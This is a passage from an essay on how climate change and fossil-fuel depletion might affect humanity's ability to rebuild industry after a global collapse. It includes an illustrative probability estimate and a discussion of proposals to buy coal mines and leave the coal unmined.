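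Baum and colleagues also note that ancient China, Greece, India and Rome all had sophisticated farming societies and wide trade without developing industry, so Britain's industrial revolution may have needed an unusual combination of causes. They expect, though with little confidence, that later civilisations will be smaller than ours, mainly because fossil fuels will be depleted. Their even odds look too pessimistic to me for a collapse that leaves hundreds of millions of people and most libraries, and more reasonable for one that leaves scattered villages for thousands of years. This is a judgement, since there has been only one industrial revolution to learn from.

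Warming could matter more by hindering recovery from a collapse than by causing one. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some disaster destroys industry worldwide this century, and a 90% chance that survivors rebuild it. The chance of permanent loss is then 0.2%. If a hotter climate with poorer harvests cut the odds of rebuilding to 85%, that chance would rise to 0.3%. The extra 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times Halstead's best guess for all the indirect routes. These inputs are again invented, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Baum and colleagues note that greenhouse gases will also postpone the next ice age, which might otherwise end farming in many places.

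### Leaving some coal behind

MacAskill thinks survivors would probably rebuild, but worries that they might fail if earlier generations had used up the fossil fuels. 80,000 Hours put to Dartnell the argument that this is a reason to stop burning these fuels as soon as possible. Dartnell answered that oil would be hard to get but plenty of coal remains near the surface, especially in China and Russia.

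The quantities support him. Britain mined roughly four billion tonnes of coal between 1750 and 1870, about as much as the world now burns in five months. The United States alone has 250 billion tonnes left to mine, according to Building the World. But reserve figures count what companies can extract with diesel excavators and explosives. Survivors with picks and carts could reach only part of that, and only if they lived near a suitable seam. Nobody has a good measurement of how much coal they could reach, so the claim that enough would remain is an informed guess. At today's rate of use, reserves would last more than a century, so exhaustion would mainly be a problem for people recovering from a collapse in the twenty-second century or later, after the world had long failed to switch to other energy.

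MacAskill proposed that philanthropists buy a coal mine and leave the coal in the ground. Halstead's *Should we buy coal mines* draws on about 50 hours of research into the idea and conversations with more than ten experts. The lease is often the cheapest part, because a buyer would also have to restore the land and compensate the coal's owner for lost royalties. For North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, the world's largest coal mine, the total would be more than $6 billion. The mine produces about as much coal each year as all of England and Wales did in the early 1850s. There are also legal obstacles. On federal land in the United States, a leaseholder who does not mine the coal loses the lease, and Germany excluded Greenpeace from bidding for a mine.

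Commenters on Halstead's post suggested buying deposits that nobody can yet mine at a profit, which would cost far less, or storing coal that has already been mined. *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* proposes a government stockpile. Survivors could use a heap of coal near a river more easily than a deep seam, but it would help only those who lived nearby. If clean energy keeps getting cheaper, most of the remaining coal will stay underground even if nobody buys the deposits.
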